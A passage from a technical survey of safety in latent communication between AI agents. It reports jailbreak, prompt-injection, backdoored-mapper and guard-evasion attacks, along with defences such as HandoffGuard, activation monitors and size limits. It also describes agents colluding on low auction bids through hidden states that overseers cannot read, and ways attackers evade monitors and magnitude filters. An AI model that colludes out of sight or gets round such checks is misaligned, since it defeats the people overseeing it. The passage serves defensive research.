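| With p2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 14.0 |

Baser and colleagues also wrapped 159 harmless instructions in the jailbreak templates. With p1, the receivers refused at most 1.3% of them in any template. With p2, Llama refused 87.4% of the harmless role-play requests, and Ministral refused 11.3% of those styled as encyclopaedia articles. So p2 seems to have partly learned to refuse the template itself. A service using p2 with Llama would turn away most of the many people who use role-play for innocent purposes. The researchers recommend p1 by default.

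The guards also removed most of the gains from harmful templates. With p1, Qwen's role-play ASR fell from 50.9% to 25.2%, almost exactly its native rate. On Llama, however, the guards made "distractor" templates, which surround a harmful request with unrelated tasks, more effective. These succeeded 45–62% of the time with the guards, against 29.6% natively. The paper does not explain this. The guards learned from plain requests, so their corrections may work less well when the harmful part is a small portion of a longer prompt. An operator who tested only plain requests and role-play would have missed this increase.

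### Injections blocked only by refusal

HandoffGuard looks more successful against prompt injection than it is. Baser and colleagues ran the unchanged Llama guards with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the receiver. On AlpacaFarm, p1 lowered the share of planted instructions that the model carried out from 29.6% to 10.0%, and p2 lowered it to zero.

Most of the drop came from refusals. With p1, the model refused 24.2% of the inputs that contained an injection, up from 7.4% without a guard, and none of the clean ones. With p2, it refused 94% of the injected inputs and 18% of the clean ones. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, whereas a model with a working injection defence ignores the planted instruction and does what the user asked. Baser and colleagues suggest that the guards, which were trained on harmful requests, respond to the planted phrase "Hacked!" as if it were one.

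Refusing is safer than obeying a stranger's instructions, but it could let anyone who can plant text on a page stop the agent from processing that page. The guard may also fail to refuse injections that sound harmless, such as an instruction to forward a file, because nothing in its training would mark them as dangerous.

### Attackers who know the guard

A defence can look strong simply because the attack wasn't designed to evade it, so Baser and colleagues also tested attackers who had the guard's weights. All reported tests are against p2. Each cell gives the ASR without a guard, then the ASR with p2, and the receiver's native rate in brackets.

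| What the attacker can change | Ministral 3 (%) | Qwen3 (%) | Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's input embeddings, within a size limit | 68 → 38 (about 21) | 53 → 20 (12) | 83 → 43 (27) |
| A suffix on the request | 65 → 45 (26–35) | 20–40 → 10–30 (10–20) | 30–40 → 20–40 (20–30) |
| Sender's weights | 93.3 → 73.3 (25.0) | 80.0 → 87.5 (18.8) | 87.9 → 75.0 (30.0) |
| Sender's weights, without knowing the guard | not tested | 80.0 → 12.1 (18.8) | 87.9 → 9.2 (30.0) |

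With p2 in place, bounded disturbances to the sender's input had to be about twice as large to succeed. Large enough disturbances succeeded against every system, guarded or not. The attack requires access to the sender's software, because no typed prompt can produce arbitrary embeddings.

Suffixes optimised through the guard did no better than those optimised without one. That is mildly encouraging, but the tests used a reduced search effort, with 20 requests for Ministral and only 10 for each of the other families. With 10 requests, a single answer changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

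An attacker who fine-tuned the sender against the guard defeated it in all three model families, with attack success rates between 73.3% and 87.5%. For Qwen, the rate was higher than without the guard. The receiver's hidden states still represented the requests as harmful, but the tampered sender used the cache to make the receiver begin its answer by complying. The guard's correction and the attack thus both depend on the first few words of the answer.

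Knowledge of the guard made a large difference. When the attacker fine-tuned the sender without that knowledge, p2 held ASR to 12.1% for Qwen and 9.2% for Llama, below the native rates. Baser and colleagues conclude that operators must keep the guard's weights private. Secrecy may give less protection than these figures suggest, because the training recipe and the models are public, so an attacker could train a substitute guard and fine-tune a sender against it. Whether that sender would also get past the operator's real guard is probably the most important open question for anyone who intends to rely on the method.

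The operator would want the same tests for p1, the recommended setting. Its training included no disturbed inputs, so it probably resists them less well than p2.

### Privacy corrections at the sender

HandoffGuard takes its basic idea, a learned change to a shared cache, from *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), which instead tries to stop caches from leaking private information. An agent may hold a medical record or a retrieved document that other agents should not see, and its cache encodes that text even if the agent never writes it out.

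Prompts can also be recovered from mapped caches, because any useful mapper must reproduce the first-layer states that make recovery possible. Sending only deeper layers would not help much, since Baser and colleagues recovered 51–86% of the tokens from those layers in mapped Qwen caches.

In LCGuard, the sender transforms its keys and values before sending them:

m = g(K, V)

A decoder, playing the attacker, learns to reconstruct the private input s from the message m. Its loss is the average of −log p(s | m), which is low when reconstruction succeeds. The transformation g learns to keep that loss high while keeping the task loss low:

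minimise over g, maximise over the decoder: L_task − β L_rec

The weight β sets how much task performance the operator will give up for privacy. The paper prints the second term with a plus sign, but the training it describes needs a minus. Training alternates between the transformation and the decoder, so the transformation has to withstand a decoder that keeps adapting to it. If the decoder does no better with m than by guessing from general knowledge of such inputs, the message has leaked nothing to that decoder.

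Asif and colleagues trained one version against a decoder given a single message and another against a decoder given all the messages in the system. The second is more cautious, because an attacker can combine messages to recover details that are faint in each one. With Qwen3-4B agents on two privacy benchmarks and two arrangements of agents, this version cut a leakage score from 0.58–0.77 to 0.17–0.20 on a scale of 0 to 1. Task scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04 and helpfulness by 0.06 to 0.07.

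This success does not carry over to harmful requests, because LCGuard defines an unsafe message as one from which a decoder can recover private input. A receiver's own cache is unsafe by that definition because it reveals the prompt, yet the receiver refuses as its developers intended when it uses that cache. A cache from a de-aligned sender could pass the privacy test easily and still lead the receiver to comply with a harmful request. The transformation might also remove details that help a receiver recognise such a request, though nobody has measured this.

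LCGuard runs at the sender and protects an honest agent from eavesdroppers and curious partners, but an attacker who controls the sender can leave it out. HandoffGuard runs at the receiver, where the operator can apply it to every cache that arrives.

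## Auditing links, monitoring messages and limiting their size

Repairs and corrections help once an operator knows that a handoff is unsafe. The operator can look for problems by testing the system before deployment and monitoring it in use. Limits on what one model can send another might reduce the damage from an attack that testing and monitoring miss.

### Why the usual checks miss a bad link

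An operator has two obvious ways to check a new mapper: measure how closely it reproduces the receiver's own cache, and test how well the receiver then does on ordinary tasks. The first check averages over too many components to reveal a loss of refusal. Suppose the keys at one layer have 1,000 independent components of equal variance, and refusal depends on one of them. A mapper that erased that component and reproduced the other 999 perfectly would still capture 99.9% of the variation. Baser and colleagues' ridge mappers all lost at least 6% of the variation, so an operator could not pick out a 0.1% loss from the score.

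Accuracy tests miss harmful links for the simpler reason that mathematics and science questions contain nothing the receiver should refuse. In Huzaifa and colleagues' mixture system, the most harmful links produced more accurate answers than the clean ones.

Testing with harmful requests would catch those links but would miss a mapper with a hidden trigger, which can look safer than a clean one until the trigger appears. Searching for the trigger is rarely practical. If it could be any pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion candidates, and the operator would have to try each with several harmful requests.

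Controlling how the mapper is made is more useful against triggers. A ridge mapper takes little compute to fit, so many operators could fit their own on text they trust instead of downloading one. Refitting the mapper on the supplier's text would be less useful, because poisoned text would produce the same backdoor.

### Comparing the whole system with native inference

A fuller audit sends each request to both the complete system and the receiver alone, with the same prompt format and decoding settings. The operator counts how many answers changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way. Both sets of answers should come from the same experiment, because Baser and colleagues found that independent runs could differ by up to 2 points.

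The audit also needs enough requests. If 40 of 240 verdicts change, the rise in compliance is significant under the exact McNemar test only if at least 27 change towards compliance and at most 13 change the other way. The smallest detectable rise is then 5.8 percentage points, so an audit with a few dozen requests would find only large effects.

The attacks already described suggest what to include:

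- plain harmful requests from at least two benchmarks, since one mapper showed almost no change on HarmBench but a large one on StrongREJECT
- the same requests in jailbreak templates and after several model switches
- documents with planted instructions, if agents read outside content
- a de-aligned copy of the sender, because that attack succeeded in every setting
- safe requests, both plain and in the same templates, to detect excessive refusal
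- ordinary tasks that need long answers, because multiple-choice scores can stay high after longer answers collapse

A low refusal count does not show that the system still works. After repeated handoffs, the damaged receivers in Baser and colleagues' study kept answering ordinary questions but got most of them wrong.

A quicker check is to measure, with and without the link, how likely the receiver is to open with a refusal. This takes one pass per request and no judge, so the operator can run it on thousands of requests. The operator still needs to check full answers, because a reply can open with a refusal and then comply.

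### Testing one link at a time

When a system with several links fails the audit, the operator can look for the responsible link by replacing each one in turn with a trusted link and checking whether harmful compliance falls. The single-link attacks by Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that this method would fail if more than one link were bad.

In the mixture system, one corrupted link did almost as much harm as two. If both links were corrupted, replacing either one would therefore lower the score by only about 1 to 3 points, and the operator might conclude that neither was corrupted. In the sequential system, the same replacement would change the score by less than 5 points.

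Starting with trusted links and adding the suspect ones one at a time works much better. In both systems, adding either corrupted link raises the score by at least 30 points. These figures are only a guide, because the researchers trained each single-link attack separately instead of removing links from the doubly corrupted systems. An operator with no trusted links can start with text, if the agents can also communicate that way.

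The audit has to be repeated whenever the sender, mapper or prompt format changes, because a result for one combination says little about another.

### What text filters can see

An input filter checks the request before the sender encodes it. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, is a common choice. Such a filter should help against the de-aligned senders that Baser and colleagues tested, because the requests in those tests were plainly harmful. It will probably miss more requests when an attacker disguises them. To stop indirect prompt injection, the filter would also have to check every page and tool result that a subagent fetches.

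The agents may exchange no text that a monitor could filter. Neither a written statement sent with the cache nor a prompt recovered from it shows whether the receiver will refuse.

An output filter checks the final answer. It is probably the most useful text check, because its result does not depend on how the attack influenced the receiver. Neither Huzaifa and colleagues nor Baser and colleagues tested their attacks against an output filter. Such a test would need separate models for the filter and the judge, because a single model doing both jobs would block every answer it labels harmful and so score perfectly. Baser and colleagues' two judges agreed on 91.2% of answers, so a filter built on one of them would probably let through some answers that the other labels harmful.

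Output filters are weaker when the harm lies in an action. In an auction experiment in *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026), agents used hidden states to agree on low bids. The public record contained only the bids, and each one could have been honest.

### Monitors that read hidden states

An activation monitor reads a model's hidden states instead of its words. Abdelnabi and colleagues developed an early version for prompt injection in *Get My Drift?*, first posted in 2024, which also produced the TaskTracker benchmark. They compare the model's state after it reads the user's instruction u with its state after it has also read outside data d:

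Δ = h(u, d) − h(u)

A planted instruction changes the task, whereas a harmless document only adds information. A classifier learns to distinguish these two kinds of change.

Baser and colleagues note that such detectors assume the defended model computed the states itself. When a subagent's cache arrives through a mapper, Δ also reflects the mapper's errors and the difference between the two models. A detector trained on the model's own states may therefore raise false alarms or miss attacks. Retraining it on mapped caches might help, but this seems untested.

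*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses a simpler method, which averages the activations of normally behaving agents and flags any agent whose activations are far from that average. The method examines each agent separately, so it does not depend on the topology. However, a poisoned link leaves the sender's activations unchanged, so the monitor would also have to examine the receiver's states.

### Judging the request or predicting the reply

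A monitor that looks for harm may really be detecting the model's own plan to refuse. This would make it a poor safeguard against attacks that weaken refusal, because the warning would weaken too. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this with 38 activation monitors on 15 models that read their prompts natively. They write a monitor's score for a prompt x as

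s(x) = a J(x) + b P(x) + ε

where J is a judgment of the request, P reflects the model's tendency to refuse it, and ε is the remainder. It isn't possible to calculate a and b directly, so the researchers looked at prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed. Let π_A be the probability that A's monitor scores a prompt A refused above one A answered, and define π_B in the same way. Their statistic is

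Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both monitors judge only the request, they rank the prompts identically. The prompts that A refused are the ones B answered, so a value of 0.6 for A means 0.4 for B, and Π is zero. If each monitor follows its own model's decision, both values could be 0.7, giving a Π of 0.4. For comparison, the models' own probability of opening with a refusal gave a Π of 0.45–0.49.

The result depended on where the monitor read the hidden states. At the last token of the user's instruction, the signal was largely independent of the model's decision to refuse, but it became much less reliable when the researchers reworded the prompts. Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues designed for this position, ranked prompts less accurately in every model than a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. At the last token before the reply, the signal closely followed the model's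 decision. With thresholds set so that the monitors flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, monitors at this position caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. Part of this difference arose because the researchers identified refusals by keyword matching, which missed some of them.

These findings are discouraging for mapped handoffs. The receiver processes only the last prompt token, so it never computes a hidden state at the end of the instruction, where a monitor would be most independent of refusal. The sender does compute that state, but an attacker may control the sender. With soft tokens, the receiver processes the query itself, so the operator can monitor either position.

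### What the refusal probe shows

Baser and colleagues took refusal-direction readings at the last prompt token, which show how this problem appears in a handoff. Each cell gives the mean reading on harmful requests, where 1 is typical of harmful prompts, followed by the HarmBench attack success rate (ASR). The guard is p2, the stronger version of HandoffGuard.

| | Ministral 3 | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
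|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 0.72 / 25.0% | 0.72 / 18.8% | 0.71 / 30.0% |
| De-aligned sender, no guard | 0.41 / 57.1% | 0.20 / 60.4% | 0.41 / 51.7% |
| De-aligned sender, with guard | 0.76 / 9.2% | 0.70 / 16.2% | 0.68 / 14.6% |
| Sender trained against the guard, with guard | 0.78 / 73.3% | 0.71 / 87.5% | 0.81 / 75.0% |

With an ordinary de-aligned sender, a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would, on average, treat these harmful requests as harmless. The guard restores both the monitor's reading and the refusals.

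A normal reading does not show that the receiver will refuse. With a sender trained against the guard, the reading is between 0.71 and 0.81, at or above the native level, yet the receiver usually complies. Without the guard, the same sender gives readings of only 0.31 to 0.40.

The probe might still help detect harmful requests under this attack, since its readings are high. An operator could look for cases where the hidden state resembles that of a harmful request but the answer opens with "Sure". Nobody has tested this combination, and the table's averages do not show how many individual requests a threshold would catch. An attacker who knows how a monitor works can also train or search for messages that evade it.

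### Comparing a message with a blocked one

Monitoring also depends on what information the messages contain. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a study presented at ICML 2026, analysed the hidden states of a four-agent system on mathematics, science and coding tasks. A linear classifier could identify the type of task almost perfectly, and the states also revealed each agent's role. Most of the available space was effectively unused, which should make unusual messages easier to spot, but an attacker could keep to the part that ordinary messages use. The study did not test whether harmful intent is as easy to detect as the type of task.

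Kaur and colleagues built a monitor specifically for latent messages and tested it in their auctions. In the latent attack, a fixed vector, optimised to encourage low bids, replaced the sender's normal message. The monitor learned only from harmless messages and combined three measures. The first is how far a message lies from normal ones, averaged over its m components:

S₁ = (1/m) Σ ((x_j − μ_j) / σ_j)²

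Here μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of component j in normal messages. The second compares the receiver's bids with a matched control, preferably the same situation with the message blocked:

S₂ = max(0, E_q[bid] − E_p[bid]) + 5 KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the distribution of bids with the message and q the distribution without it. The third uses a small network trained to reconstruct normal messages from a few features, and looks for poor reconstruction and rare features. The table gives the AUROC for each measure.

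| Measure | Agents from one model family | Agents from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual message | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Changed behaviour | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Unusual features | 0.781 | 0.629 |
| All three in sequence | 0.993 | 0.854 |

An unusual vector alone was weak evidence, especially between model families. The combination worked much better, but these scores count both latent collusion and collusion in public text as attacks. The test was also quite favourable, because the receiver's prompt told it that a private message followed and asked it to infer the sender's intentions, and the monitor had a matched control for every case.

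The comparison with a blocked message could be adapted to refusals. In Huzaifa and colleagues' two-agent system, the probability that the receiver opened with a refusal was 0.82 on its own and 0.29 with the trained link. Using these probabilities instead of bids gives S₂ ≈ 0.53 + 5 × 0.67 ≈ 3.9. The untrained link raised the probability to 0.94, which gives a score of only about 0.3.

However, the high score comes from a clean link, trained only on mathematics. Kaur and colleagues set their alarm thresholds at the 95th percentile for harmless messages. An operator who calibrated a refusal monitor on a clean link's usual effects could accept the loss of safety as normal. It is safer to use the receiver's behaviour without the message as the baseline.

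This control takes little extra computation with soft tokens because the receiver already has the query. In a mapped handoff, blocking the cache also removes the request, so the control has to be native inference, and running it every time would cancel out what the handoff saves. The operator could run it on a random sample, or on requests that a text filter flags. If a check fails, native inference also provides a fallback answer.

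### Limits on size and number

A limit on messages would apply even to attacks that no monitor recognises. The operator could cap the length of each vector, its norm, and the number of vectors per request. As far as is publicly known, nobody has tested whether norm or rate limits on latent messages reduce harmful compliance.

A simple linear model shows why the two caps belong together. Suppose each soft token z adds w·z to the log-odds of refusal, where w is a fixed vector:

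ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + w·z₁ + w·z₂ + … + w·z_n

When the refusal probability falls from 0.82 to 0.29, its log-odds fall from ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.52 to ln(0.29/0.71) ≈ −0.90, a shift of about 2.4. Divided equally among 80 vectors, the shift is about 0.03 each. One such vector would lower the refusal probability only from 0.82 to about 0.816, so no single vector would look dangerous.

If none of the n vectors is longer than B, the largest possible shift is n‖w‖B. A defence must limit both the number of vectors and their length, because an attacker can compensate for a limit on one by increasing the other. To keep the refusal probability above 0.75 in this example, the total shift must stay below about 0.42. That allows 13 vectors that each contribute 0.03, or 80 that each contribute about 0.005. The count must include every sender and every round, since two experts that each send 80 vectors provide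 160.

Testing a limit with random vectors would make it look safer than it is. The receiver in the two-agent system uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a random vector typically has only about 1/45 of the effect of an equally long vector aimed along w.

Real receivers are not linear, so the effect of each vector depends on the request and the other vectors, and attention may give one vector far more weight than the rest. Many models also rescale their inputs at the first layer, which may make a cap on vector length less effective. The example shows why an operator would need both limits, but it can't be used to choose their values.

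There is some evidence from systems that already restrict their messages. Huzaifa and colleagues' links send at most 80 vectors per handoff and end in layer normalisation, which in its standard form is

LN(x) = γ · (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + β

Without the normalisation's scale γ and shift β, every vector of 2,048 numbers would have a length of about 45. Both are trainable in standard implementations, so training can still make the link produce longer vectors. Even fixing the vectors' length would not restrict their direction. The reward-guided attack succeeded despite the normalisation and the cap on the number of vectors.

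Brito and Baquero tested a filter that rejects caches with abnormal magnitudes. Beheshti and Xu report that it detected none of 65 white-box attacks optimised while keeping magnitudes normal. Those attacks caused wrong answers, not harmful compliance, but they show that an attacker can work within a size limit. Bounded disturbances to a sender's input did raise harmful compliance, even with a guard in place.

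Limiting how often a conversation can switch models should reduce the damage from repeated mapping. But the strongest chains often had only two or three switches, so the limit would have to be very low, and even a single handoff can weaken refusal. A cap on requests per user would mainly hinder attackers who search for working prompts through the service, since anyone with copies of the models and link could search offline.

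### Compression and mixed messages

Compression would reduce what an attacker can send, but it might also remove information that the receiver needs in order to refuse. Beheshti and Xu describe a method by Li and colleagues that keeps only 10–20% of the positions in a cache handed to another agent. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) reports that its system, Interlat, still performs competitively with compressed hidden-state messages. Both methods aim to make communication more efficient, and neither result shows that compressed messages are safer.

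The closest evidence comes from single models. *AnchorKV* cites a 2024 report that ordinary cache compression provides essentially no defence against jailbreaks, and adds a safety term to the rule for choosing which tokens to keep. Compressing a cache before passing it between agents would probably require a similar term, since tokens that matter little for accuracy may matter for refusing harmful requests.

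The operator could also restrict the kind of state agents can send. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, embeddings carry the least information because they contain none of the sender's intermediate computation, hidden states carry more, and full caches carry the most. A stricter rule would replace each soft token with the nearest word embedding. This would reduce an 80-token message from about 2.6 million bits (80 vectors of 2,048 16-bit numbers) to about 1,400 (80 choices from a vocabulary of 150,000). A filter could then read the message as a sequence of words, though the words might make little sense and the message would probably lose much of its usefulness.

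A mixed system could send trusted background as internal states but pass instructions and outside documents as text, so that the receiver reads the riskiest material itself. Adding a written summary to an unrestricted cache would not have this benefit. Splitting messages this way would save less time and fewer tokens than sending everything as internal states, and published mappers do not yet support it.

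Restricting latent messages may reduce accuracy more in some systems than in others. In *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, removing the transfer between agents gave similar or better results on mathematics and science. On coding tasks, latent collaboration beat single agents, but text messages did substantially better than both. In Huzaifa and colleagues' two-agent system, by contrast, the trained link scored almost 14 points higher than text on MATH500. Operators therefore need to measure how much the latent channel improves accuracy before deciding how far to restrict it.
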